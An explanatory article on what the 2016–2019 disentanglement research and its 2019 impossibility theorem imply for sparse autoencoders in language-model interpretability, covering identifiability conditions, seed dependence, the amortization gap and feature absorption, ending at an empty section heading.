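# What disentanglement research teaches about sparse autoencoders

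## What were disentanglement researchers trying to do, and what do sparse autoencoders try to do?

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to describe complicated data, most often images, with a short list of numbers, each of which stands for one thing that helped produce the data. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come from interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. They try to split the internal state of a network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can understand. Both methods train a neural network, without labeled data, to convert its input into another form and then rebuild the input from that form. Disentanglement research was most active between about 2016 and 2019. Work on SAEs grew quickly from around 2023, and researchers have since applied them to models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

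### Factors behind images

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is a toy collection of images for testing disentanglement methods. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white shape on a black background. A program drew one image for every combination of three shapes (square, ellipse and heart), six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, which makes 737,280 images. Each image contains 4,096 pixel values, but five numbers are enough to identify it.

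Those five settings are generative factors, variables that helped to produce a data point. We know the factors of dSprites because its makers wrote the program that generated it, but nobody has a list of the factors behind a photograph. Disentanglement researchers hoped that a network given only the pixels would still find the factors and store each in its own latent variable, one of the numbers the network uses to summarise an image. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition from earlier work, in which a representation is disentangled when single latent variables respond to changes in single factors and hardly at all to changes in the others. A network could instead store size plus horizontal position in one variable and size minus horizontal position in another. This would preserve all the information, but you couldn't read the size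 or the position from either variable alone.

Researchers wanted separate variables because such variables could be reused. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a small green apple. The process that made it could also make small red apples and big green ones, so a simple classifier that uses only the shape variable keeps working when colour or size changes. Many researchers also expected disentangled representations to let later systems learn new tasks from fewer labelled examples.

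The usual starting point was the autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into a few numbers, its decoder turns the numbers back into an image, and training reduces the difference between the two images. Nothing in this objective favours meaningful numbers over scrambled ones, as long as the decoder can unscramble them. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise and a penalty. For each latent variable the encoder gives a mean and a spread instead of one value, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. The penalty grows as these ranges depart from a fixed bell curve, the same for every image. A variable that never departs from the curve carries no information about the image, so the penalty is in effect a price on information. Higgins and colleagues multiplied the price by a number β, and their β-VAE maximises

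E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image x well from the latent variables z. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's output q is from the bell curve p. With β = 1, this is the ordinary VAE objective.

Raising β can change the representation considerably. Burgess and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE with β = 150 on images of a blurred spot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latent variables, while the β-VAE used two. They argue that a high β limits how much information the latent variables can carry, so the network favours the factors that most improve reconstruction. Position comes first because a shape a few pixels out of place ruins the reconstruction. When they slowly raised the information limit in a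 simplified model of dSprites, the model encoded position first, then size, and later shape and rotation. They hypothesised that, because the encoder's noise is independent in each variable, the most efficient way to give factors different amounts of information is to give each its own variable. This argument suggests that factors will tend to separate, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

High β also made reconstructions worse. Higgins and colleagues proposed choosing its value either by looking at the images or by using a score they had devised. For the score, they generate pairs of images that share one factor and differ at random in the rest, and a simple classifier predicts the shared factor from the latent variables. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so computing it requires knowing the factors. The early papers were still confident. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised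 Deep Learning* (2016), the forerunner of β-VAE, described its approach as robust to changes of architecture, optimisation settings and datasets.

### The 2019 study

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) tested this confidence with a theorem and a very large experiment in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

The theorem is about identifiability. A solution is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions rule out every other solution, apart from trivial changes such as reordering. Locatello and colleagues proved that when two or more independent factors produce the images, there are infinitely many ways to remix the factors so that every new variable depends on every old one, while the distribution of the variables, and therefore of the images, stays the same. In the simplest case, the factors follow a round bell curve, which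 looks the same after it is rotated. A representation that disentangles the original factors entangles the remixed ones, and the images alone do not reveal which set is the true one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that more images would not help.

An inductive bias can help. This is an assumption built into a method that makes it prefer some solutions among those that fit the data equally well. For example, β-VAE prefers independent latent variables. Locatello and colleagues concluded that a method needs a bias to settle on particular solutions, and that these will be the true ones only if the bias suits the dataset. They called the result "perhaps unsurprising", since a similar one for nonlinear independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, dates from 1999. They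 did not think it showed that the task was hopeless in practice, because real data may have structure that a good bias can exploit. Experiments were needed to find out whether the biases of the popular methods were good enough.

They reimplemented six methods, all VAEs with an added or altered penalty, and six metrics of disentanglement. They trained each method on seven image datasets, including dSprites, using the same network architecture, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of more than 12,000 models. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights.

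The six methods' scores overlapped heavily. The random seed and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method, and a run with a poor setting and a good seed often beat one with a good setting and a bad seed. Locatello and colleagues fixed the range of settings in advance, so some methods might have done better with settings outside it, but that would not explain the spread between seeds.

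That spread would be harmless if a researcher could train many models and keep the best. Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to do this without labels and did not find one. Reconstruction error and other quantities computed without labels showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Settings that had scored well on a different dataset, under the same metric, did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials, compared with about half expected by chance. Some of the 12,000 models may have been well disentangled, but Bachem, a co-author of the study, wrote in *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that they seemingly cannot be identified without ground-truth labels.

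The team did not find the promised benefit either. For each model, they divided a classifier's accuracy when trained on 100 labelled examples by its accuracy when trained on 10,000, and models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. This is the weakest of the negative results, and the team warned against reading too much into it, because if none of the methods disentangles reliably, comparing the models they produce is a poor test of whether disentanglement is useful. By 2020 the team could cite work that had found disentanglement useful for fairness and abstract visual reasoning.

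They recommended that researchers state openly which inductive biases and forms of supervision a method relies on, demonstrate concrete practical benefits, and run reproducible experiments on varied datasets. They added that considering only a subset of methods, metrics and datasets can easily lead to spurious conclusions.

### Features inside a network

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A neuron is one position in this list. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Neurons that each stood for one thing would be more convenient, but they seem to be rare.

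*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation in two parts. The first is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that each feature, meaning a variable the network itself represents, has a direction in the space of activations. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. How much the hypothesis claims depends on what counts as a feature. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), such claims are well defined only for a particular model, a place in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset.

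The other part is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming the corners of a pentagon. Reading one feature in such a crowded space also picks up traces of others, but features that are rarely present seldom interfere with each other, and a nonlinear function can cut off small traces. Spaces with many dimensions have far more room for nearly perpendicular directions.

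It is harder to establish whether large models do the same. Neurons with several meanings are consistent with this but do not prove it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that such neurons also arise when perfectly orthogonal feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes.

If the story is right, one can try to recover the directions afterwards from a large collection of activations. An SAE is a network with one wide hidden layer that does this. Write x for an activation with N numbers. The SAE computes

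z = σ(W x + b)

x̂ = D z + b′

The encoder (the matrix W, the offset b and the function σ) turns x into the code z, a list of K numbers with K much larger than N. The decoder (D and b′) turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the activation. Each column of D is a direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. A latent is one of the K hidden units together with its column. In the basic version, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative values by zero, and training minimises

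‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in the code, known as the L1 penalty, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger α gives sparser codes and worse reconstruction, much as a larger β does in β-VAE. The TopK version drops the penalty and minimises only the reconstruction error. Its σ keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, so L0, the number of latents active on an input, cannot exceed k.

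To interpret a latent, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Shu and colleagues show a latent that activates on a passage about cooking starch. Its direction raises the scores of "food" and "products" as the model's next word.

A VAE encodes an image in a narrow layer, with ten latent variables in the 2019 study, whereas an SAE encodes an activation in a very wide layer and lets only a few units be active. These designs reflect different assumptions about how many variables matter. Elhage and colleagues observe that disentanglement research often assumed a small number of important variables, and they suggest that it may have struggled because a great many rare variables, each unimportant alone, matter together.

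### Four points of comparison

SAE researchers have drawn the parallel themselves. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) modeled their work on the vision studies. They trained small language models on artificial languages with known grammars, trained SAEs on the activations, and then ran the models on the SAEs' reconstructions. With TopK SAEs on a language of arithmetic expressions, 99.88% of the outputs were valid when nothing was rescaled, but none were valid when the inputs and reconstructions were rescaled. Menon and colleagues saw no clear trend across settings and compared this with the 2019 findings. Locatello himself later co-wrote a study of the problem, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026). The main points of comparison are non-identifiability, dependence on the seed, metrics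 without ground truth, and reliance on sparsity.

Identifiability can mean two things for an SAE. In the ambitious sense, training recovers the features that the network uses. Nelson and colleagues consider this impossible to evaluate while nobody knows the true features, and they define a more modest sense. In theirs, two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data should learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Such agreement does not show that the latents match the network's features, but without it, claiming to have found those features is premature.

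In the 2019 study, a new seed changed how well a model scored against known factors, whereas the worry with SAEs is that a new seed changes which features a researcher reports. Nelson and colleagues add that two runs can learn the same dictionary and still assign different codes to the same activation.

Sparse autoencoders are harder to evaluate than disentanglement methods were. Disentanglement researchers could check every answer on labeled datasets such as dSprites, and they ran into trouble when they had no labels. No such labels have ever existed for a real language model. Shu and colleagues call this lack of ground truth the basic difficulty in evaluating SAEs. Researchers rely instead on indirect evidence such as reconstruction error, sparsity, and how well a verbal description predicts when a latent is active.

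SAEs use sparsity as their inductive bias, where β-VAE used independence. Sparsity is in one respect a stronger assumption. Mixing several sparse variables generally produces variables that are no longer sparse, so the assumption disfavors many of the remixed solutions that were a problem for disentanglement. Researchers in dictionary learning, the older statistical field that studies this problem, have proved that the right dictionary and codes can be recovered under certain conditions, such as when no two directions are too similar. Nelson and colleagues write that it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet such conditions.

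## Does the 2019 impossibility theorem apply to sparse dictionaries?

The theorem as stated does not apply to sparse dictionaries, because it lets the decoder be any function and assumes only that the factors are independent, whereas an SAE has a linear decoder and sparse codes. Together, these restrictions can leave only one dictionary that fits the data, and mathematicians worked out conditions for this years before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. It is much less clear that trained SAEs meet those conditions.

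### How the theorem remixes the factors

The theorem assumes that the joint probability density of the factors is the product of their separate densities. Locatello and colleagues then build a remixing function f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, so that every factor is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard bell curve. The factors now form a round Gaussian cloud.
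3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. Every coordinate is now a mix of all the old ones, but the cloud looks the same.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

Infinitely many matrices work in step 3, so there are infinitely many such functions. The images do not change, because a new decoder can undo f and then apply the old decoder. The construction works for uniform factors as well as Gaussian ones. Locatello and colleagues proved the theorem only for independent factors, though they expected a similar result for dependent ones.

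### The same argument in two dimensions

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent draws from a standard bell curve, and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The new variables have the same spread as the old ones and zero correlation, which for jointly Gaussian variables means that they are independent. A linear decoder doesn't help here. If an activation is x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, then it is also

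x = u₁ · (d₁ + d₂)/√2 + u₂ · (d₂ − d₁)/√2

so the turned directions explain the activations exactly as well as d₁ and d₂ do.

If only one of the two entries can be active at a time, the codes lie on the horizontal and vertical axes, forming a cross. The point (3, 0) becomes roughly (2.12, −2.12) on the turned axes. Every point except the origin needs one active entry on the original axes and two on the turned ones. The L1 penalty is also lower on the original axes, where the absolute values for (3, 0) add up to 3, compared with 4.24 on the turned axes. An SAE limited to one active latent per input could not use the turned axes.

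Sparse dictionary codes fall outside the theorem's premises. An entry that is exactly zero much of the time has no probability density, and entries that are active only when others are inactive are not independent. Codes that are independent and usually close to zero, but never exactly zero, do satisfy the premises. The theorem still gives a function f for them, but f is nonlinear because the percentile steps cancel only for Gaussian variables. A linear decoder only adds up weighted columns, so it cannot undo a nonlinear f. This excludes the nonlinear remixes, and sparsity disfavors the linear ones. Both restrictions are assumptions about the network under study, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proposes ways of testing them.

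### When do sparse codes have only one explanation?

The oldest relevant result, Comon's 1994 theorem on linear independent component analysis, shows that if a signal is a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian components, the data determine those components up to order and scale. Gaussian components are the exception because of the rotation just described. The theorem assumes there are no more components than measurements, but an SAE has many more latents than the activation has dimensions.

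With more columns than dimensions, a dictionary cannot be invertible, and uniqueness has to come from sparsity. Take three columns in two dimensions:

a = (1, 0),  b = (0, 1),  c = (1, 1)

Any two of the columns a, b and c are linearly independent, but all three together are not, since a + b = c. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, which is 3 here. No two columns point along the same line, so an activation has at most one code with a single active latent. Codes with two active latents are not unique, since the activation (2, 1) equals both 2a + b and a + c.

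*Can we allow linear dependencies in the dictionary* (2013) shows that if a code has fewer active latents than half the dictionary's spark, no other code for the same activation has as few. If the spark is 2, this rule covers only the code with no active latents. This matters for SAEs because their dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite columns, as Nelson and colleagues note from earlier work. A dictionary with an exactly opposite pair has spark 2. A ReLU or TopK SAE avoids part of this problem because its codes contain no negative values, but it can still represent the activation d as either d alone or 2d + 1·(−d).

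So far we have assumed that the dictionary is known. An SAE has to learn it along with the codes, which is harder. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the same spark condition is enough, provided the data are varied. At level k, the condition requires that two different codes with at most k active latents never produce the same activation. If the true dictionary satisfies it, any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with k-sparse codes is the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its columns.

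The proof is easiest to follow for k = 1. If a second dictionary B also explains every activation with a single column, each column of the true dictionary A must be a multiple of some column of B. If two columns of A matched the same column of B, they would be multiples of each other, which the spark condition forbids. The columns therefore match one to one. For larger k, activations that share the same k active latents span a k-dimensional subspace. With enough samples, the subspaces of A and B must coincide, and a combinatorial lemma then implies that the columns match too.

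Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved an earlier version in 2006 under stronger assumptions. According to Hillar and Sommer, that version assumed that the rival dictionary also satisfied the spark condition, that every code had exactly k active latents, and that every possible set of k latents occurred in at least k + 1 samples in general position. Hillar and Sommer dropped the restrictions on the rival dictionary and required only that its codes be sparse.

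Both results assume an enormous amount of data. Hillar and Sommer's random version uses k + 1 samples for every possible set of k latents. Nelson and colleagues used 4,096 latents with 40 active at a time, which gives about 3 × 10⁹⁶ such sets, but they trained on 512 million activations. These sample sizes are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, found that noisy data can still determine some or all of the columns when only a polynomial number of these sets occurs, when the spark condition fails, or when the assumed dictionary is too large.

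### Near-duplicates and noise

The spark does not distinguish nearly parallel columns from perpendicular ones. A random dictionary in 768 dimensions has spark 769 with probability one, so the spark condition at k = 40 is easy to meet. But real reconstructions contain errors, which make nearly dependent columns almost as much trouble as dependent ones. There are two stricter measures.

A dictionary's coherence, M, is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its columns. Codes with fewer than (1 + 1/M)/2 active latents are unique, and minimizing the L1 norm finds them. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) points out that this condition is usually far stricter than the spark rule. It can be impossible for large SAEs to satisfy. Among 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least about 0.033 (the Welch bound),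 so the condition can never cover more than 15 active latents. It therefore guarantees nothing for an SAE with 40 active latents, whatever dictionary the SAE learns.

The other is the restricted isometry property (RIP), which looks at small groups of columns together. A dictionary D has it at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z. In other words, any small group of columns is nearly perpendicular. Suppose that this holds with δ < 1 for codes with up to 2k active latents. The difference between two different k-sparse codes has at most 2k active latents, so D cannot turn it into zero, and the codes must produce different activations. The activations also differ by at least √(1 − δ) times as much as the codes do, so a small error in the activation means a small error in the code.

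Random dictionaries have the property with high probability when the number of dimensions exceeds some constant times k·log(K/k), where K is the number of latents and k is the number active at once. For 40 active latents out of 4,096, k·log(K/k) is about 185, so 768 dimensions might be enough, depending on the constant. However, learned dictionaries aren't random, and checking the property exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists.

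*Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses the spark condition to explain why SAEs might work. In its analysis, a network with enough neurons that learns to classify identifies the underlying variables only up to an arbitrary linear transformation, so the ambiguity of the turned axes remains. If the variables are sparse and the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition, sparse coding can recover them individually. But sparse coding solves an optimization problem for each input, which an SAE doesn't do.

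### Is the best solution unique for an SAE?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied Hillar and Sommer's theorem to TopK SAEs. The TopK function makes the codes k-sparse, and training pushes the reconstruction error towards zero. For the spark condition, they rely on what they call the round-trip property, which means that decoding a k-sparse code and encoding the result gives back the same code. This property implies the spark condition because if two k-sparse codes decode to the same activation, the encoder returns the same code for both, so they must be identical.

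But an SAE cannot have the round-trip property for all k-sparse codes. Let G = WD be the encoder matrix times the decoder matrix. If latents i and j are active together, the encoder recovers latent i correctly for all their values only if Gᵢᵢ = 1 and Gᵢⱼ = 0. If every pair can be active together, G must be the K × K identity matrix. This is impossible because G maps through the N-dimensional activation space, so its rank is at most N, which is smaller than K. The round trip can at best be approximate, or exact for the combinations that actually occur. Song and colleagues' argument therefore shows what an ideal TopK SAE would achieve, but doesn't prove that real ones are consistent.

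Their synthetic test fits this reading. They made activations in 8 dimensions from 16 known directions, three active at a time, and gave the SAE the right number of latents and the right k. After the best one-to-one matching, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for the standard SAE. With a real language model, researchers don't know the right number of latents or the right k in advance.

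Allowing too many active latents brings the rotation problem back. In the cross example, only one of two features is active at a time. Suppose the features have only positive strengths, and a ReLU SAE has three latents that point along the turned axes: (1, 1)/√2, (−1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The point (3, 0) activates the first and third latents at 2.12 each, and (0, 3) activates the first and second at the same strength. Both reconstructions are perfect, but no latent matches a feature. An L1 penalty would count against this solution, but the training loss of a TopK SAE with k = 2 would not.

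Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) proved a general version in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They analyze a simplified loss that is accurate when features are so rare that they almost always appear alone. This loss is zero whenever the SAE correctly reconstructs each feature's direction in isolation. With more latents than features, many encoder-decoder pairs do this, including some that recover no true feature. The loss has no L1 penalty, so the result doesn't contradict the classical theorems, which compare only codes with the same sparsity limit and dictionaries of the same size.

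*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that if the true features are extremely sparse, the best SAE is unique and recovers them exactly, but full recovery is not guaranteed in general. Sparsity therefore helps most when few features are active at once. How much it helps with real activations is uncertain because nobody knows how many true features are active at once in them.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

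Theorem 3.2 of Nelson and colleagues shows how codes can vary even when the dictionary is perfectly stable. Here is a small case of their construction, with four columns in a plane:

(1, 0),  (0, 1),  (2, 1)/√5,  (1, 2)/√5

Let k = 2. The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two columns and also about 0.745 times the sum of the last two. If codes may contain negative values, either pair can represent any activation in the plane. So for any encoder, another encoder reconstructs equally well with the same dictionary but uses different latents.

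The general theorem places all the columns in a k-dimensional subspace in the same way. It shows that such a dictionary exists but not how often training produces one. A dictionary confined to 40 of 768 dimensions would reconstruct most activations badly. The claim in the paper's abstract that different training runs are "likely" to produce different results has to rest on experiments, because Theorem 3.2 does not establish it.

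Theorem 3.6 is the positive counterpart. It considers two SAEs trained on the same data and concludes that their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, up to order and sign, if both meet these requirements:

- **Approximate isometry.** The restricted isometry property holds for the latents active on any two inputs taken together. This covers only combinations that occur in the data, instead of all possible ones.
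- **Rich supports.** For each latent, some pair of inputs has that latent and no other in common. No two latents always appear together.
- **Varied activations.** When a given set of k latents is active, their strengths vary in all k directions.
- **Low error.** The reconstruction error stays below a bound on every input.

The theorem also assumes bounded activations and codes that are the best possible for their chosen latents. The proof first shows that groups of latents in one SAE must span nearly the same subspaces as groups in the other. It then takes two groups that share exactly one latent and shows that their counterparts also share exactly one, which pairs latents across the two SAEs. The differences between the two SAEs go to zero as the error goes to zero.

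After the paper was accepted, the team translated its proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from GPT-6 Astra. They found that their assumption about varied activations was too weak and replaced it.

The theorem helps identify what matters, but it can't certify a real SAE. Putting k = 40 into the corrected proof's formulas gives a permitted error below 10⁻³³ for activations of length at most 1, however good the dictionary. Nelson and colleagues' own TopK SAE, trained on activations of the small language model Pythia-160M scaled to unit length, had a mean squared error of 0.166. The formulas are worst-case, and the true threshold may be far looser, but nobody has established one that current SAEs meet. They also caution that the stability of an SAE that meets their condition may not extend to other data.

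### Does training reach the best solution?

A unique optimum helps little if training stops elsewhere. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents. One latent responds to both features and has the decoder direction (½, ½). The other never activates. The SAE reconstructs either feature as (½, ½), so the total loss is 1, although a loss of 0 is possible. Changing only the decoder does not reduce the loss. Changing only the encoder does not reduce it either, as long as the first latent still responds to both features and the second stays inactive.

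They call such a point a spurious partial minimum and prove that one exists for a wide class of patterns in which a latent responds to several features. When concepts nest, as "border collie" does within "dog", the same analysis shows that latents can miss some of their cases. Changing the encoder and decoder together may still lower the loss from a partial minimum. In the small example, one can turn the direction (½, ½) gradually towards (1, 0), adjusting the encoder along the way, without raising the loss. The theorem identifies points where training could stall but doesn't establish how often this happens.

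Their experiments suggest that the outcome depends on the setup. On synthetic data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, a TopK SAE with 16,000 latents recovered 84.9% of the features with a cosine similarity above 0.95, while a ReLU SAE recovered none at that threshold. When they trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting inactive latents lowered the final loss, as one would expect if training had stalled in such places.

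Proving that training succeeds requires strong assumptions about the data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a modified algorithm, Bias Adaptation, recovers all the true features when activations are drawn from a specified statistical model, even if there are more features than dimensions. The proof covers only such activations, and whether a language model's activations resemble them has to be tested empirically.

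### Can a one-layer encoder compute the codes?

The argument about the matrix G also applies to an SAE that has learned the true dictionary. Its encoder must turn each activation into a code in a single pass, with one matrix and one simple nonlinear function. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder cannot recover all codes with up to k active latents, for k of at least 2, even when the restricted isometry property makes every code recoverable in principle. The difference between the encoder's code and the best possible sparse code is called the amortization gap, because the encoder spreads the computation of inference over all inputs instead of solving each one separately.

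This is a worst-case result about all possible sparse codes, and O'Neill and colleagues explain that it does not contradict earlier proofs of recovery for particular distributions. An encoder might do badly only on codes that never occur. A more capable encoder can shrink the gap, but according to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap vanishes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. When O'Neill and colleagues gave the encoder extra layers on GPT-2 activations, the learned features were also more interpretable.

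*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the same distinction. An SAE may fail to recover the underlying variables even with exact reconstruction and the correct dictionary. The paper's upper bound on the error depends on coherence and sparsity, and its lower bound comes from instability when the SAE encodes and decodes repeatedly.

Nelson and colleagues measured how much the encoder matters by replacing it with orthogonal matching pursuit, a solver that picks latents for each input one at a time. They compared the sets of active latents in pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed, using a TopK variant that allows negative activations. On synthetic data made from random directions, the overlap was 0.487 with the SAEs' own encoders and 0.914 with the solver, where 1 means identical sets. The paired SAEs had learned nearly the same dictionaries, and most of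 the mismatch in active latents came from their encoders.

On Pythia-160M the result was reversed, with 0.631 for the encoders and 0.398 for the solver. Nelson and colleagues take this as a sign that the dictionaries were not well conditioned overall, because a solver should exploit a good dictionary at least as well as an encoder does. If so, the main obstacle on real activations is the dictionary, and a better encoder alone will not remove it. Some doubt remains because the solver is also approximate.

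### Which conditions can researchers check?

| Condition | Can researchers check it on a real model? |
|---|---|
| Activations are sparse sums of fixed directions | Only indirectly, since nobody knows the true directions |
| The SAE's limit on active latents matches the true number of active features | No, for the same reason |
| The dictionary satisfies the spark condition or full restricted isometry | Not in practice at this size. Checking restricted isometry is NP-hard |
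| The dictionary has low coherence | Yes, by comparing all pairs of columns, but no dictionary of 4,096 columns in 768 dimensions is incoherent enough to cover 40 active latents |
| Approximate isometry holds on the codes that occur | Partly. Nelson and colleagues estimate an average departure from it, but the theorem needs the worst case, and their value of 0.183 for TopK on Pythia-160M would not rule out a linearly dependent group of 80 columns |
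| Every latent is the only one that some pair of inputs shares, and no two latents always appear together | Yes, by searching a large sample of codes |
| Strengths vary in every direction for each set of active latents | Hardly, because a particular set of 40 latents may almost never recur |
| Reconstruction error is low on every input | Yes, on a sample, and current SAEs miss the proven bound by a wide margin |
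| Training has reached the best solution | No. A better run can show that an earlier one fell short, but no run can show that it is the best |
| The encoder returns the best sparse code | Partly, by comparing it with an iterative solver |

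## What does sparsity favour when features are correlated or nested?

The sparsest dictionary that explains the data can be wrong even when it is unique. This happens when some features occur only together with others, which is common in language. For example, a feature for the word "short" occurs only when a feature for words starting with S does.

### A dictionary sparser than the true one

Suppose a network represents two features by perpendicular directions A and B of length 1. Feature A is present on half of all inputs. Feature B is present on half of those inputs and never without A. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct every activation perfectly with decoder columns A and B, or with A and A + B.

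| Activation | Share of inputs | Active latents with {A, B} | Active latents with {A, A + B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | none | none |
| A | 1/4 | A | A |
| A + B | 1/4 | A and B | A + B |
| Average number active | | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The fused dictionary {A, A + B} uses a third fewer active latents on average than the true dictionary. It is also the only two-column dictionary that explains every activation with a single latent, so applying the uniqueness theorems with a limit of one active latent identifies the wrong dictionary. Its L1 penalty is lower too. If every column must have length 1, the fused latent needs an activation of √2 to reconstruct A + B, and the average penalty is 0.60, compared with 0.75 for the true dictionary.

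With the fused dictionary, the latent for A is active only when B is absent. Someone who looked at its strongest examples would conclude that it detects A, but it misses half the cases of A. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption, because the more specific latent absorbs the direction of the general one.

They also proved that an SAE can move towards absorption gradually. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The latent for A has encoder direction A − δB and column A, and the latent for B has encoder direction B and column B + δA. On the activation A + B, their values are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

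(1 − δ)A + (B + δA) = A + B

for every δ. In the example above, the average L1 penalty is 0.75 − 0.25δ, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. The proof covers only this one family of SAEs, so the team also trained some. With four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, a standard SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature and still recovered the two independent ones. Absorption was partial when the general feature varied in strength, or when the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time.

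A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents per input across a batch, also showed absorption. But its limit was 2, and the stated probabilities give an average of 2.14 features per input, so this run doesn't show whether absorption would have appeared with a limit high enough for the true features.

### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues tested real SAEs on naming the first letter of a word, a task with known answers. They used Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled activations, and compared it with the closest SAE latent, but no SAE matched the probes.

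In one SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", but latent 1085, which detects that word, does. The decoder column of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but the latent activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but this effect was no longer significant when the probe's direction was first removed from the latent. So the network does use a "starts with S" direction on this word, but the SAE represents it through latent 1085 instead of latent 6510.

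To measure how common absorption is, they counted the words where the probe was correct, all the first-letter latents were silent, and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer. They found such words in every SAE they tested, including those they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and found more of them in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is conservative because it leaves out latents that weaken without going silent and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. However, it covers only the first 18 layers of Gemma, and it covers only spelling, so it doesn't show how often absorption affects more abstract concepts.

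### Splitting and compounds

Feature splitting is milder than absorption, and researchers noticed it earlier. A general latent in a narrow SAE splits into several more specific ones in a wider SAE, as when "math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. Together the two still detect the letter well, so splitting isn't necessarily harmful. With absorption, the cases a latent misses are scattered and hard to predict.

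Sparsity can also favour the wrong columns when features are unrelated. Suppose "red" and "triangle" are independent and each is present on half of all inputs. A dictionary with these two columns uses one latent per input on average. If a spare latent fires for red triangles in place of those two, the average falls to 0.75. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) mentions this example from earlier work by Till, who showed that SAEs may invent features to increase sparsity. Sparsity therefore favours learning common combinations when an SAE has more latents than there are true features.

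### Too few latents

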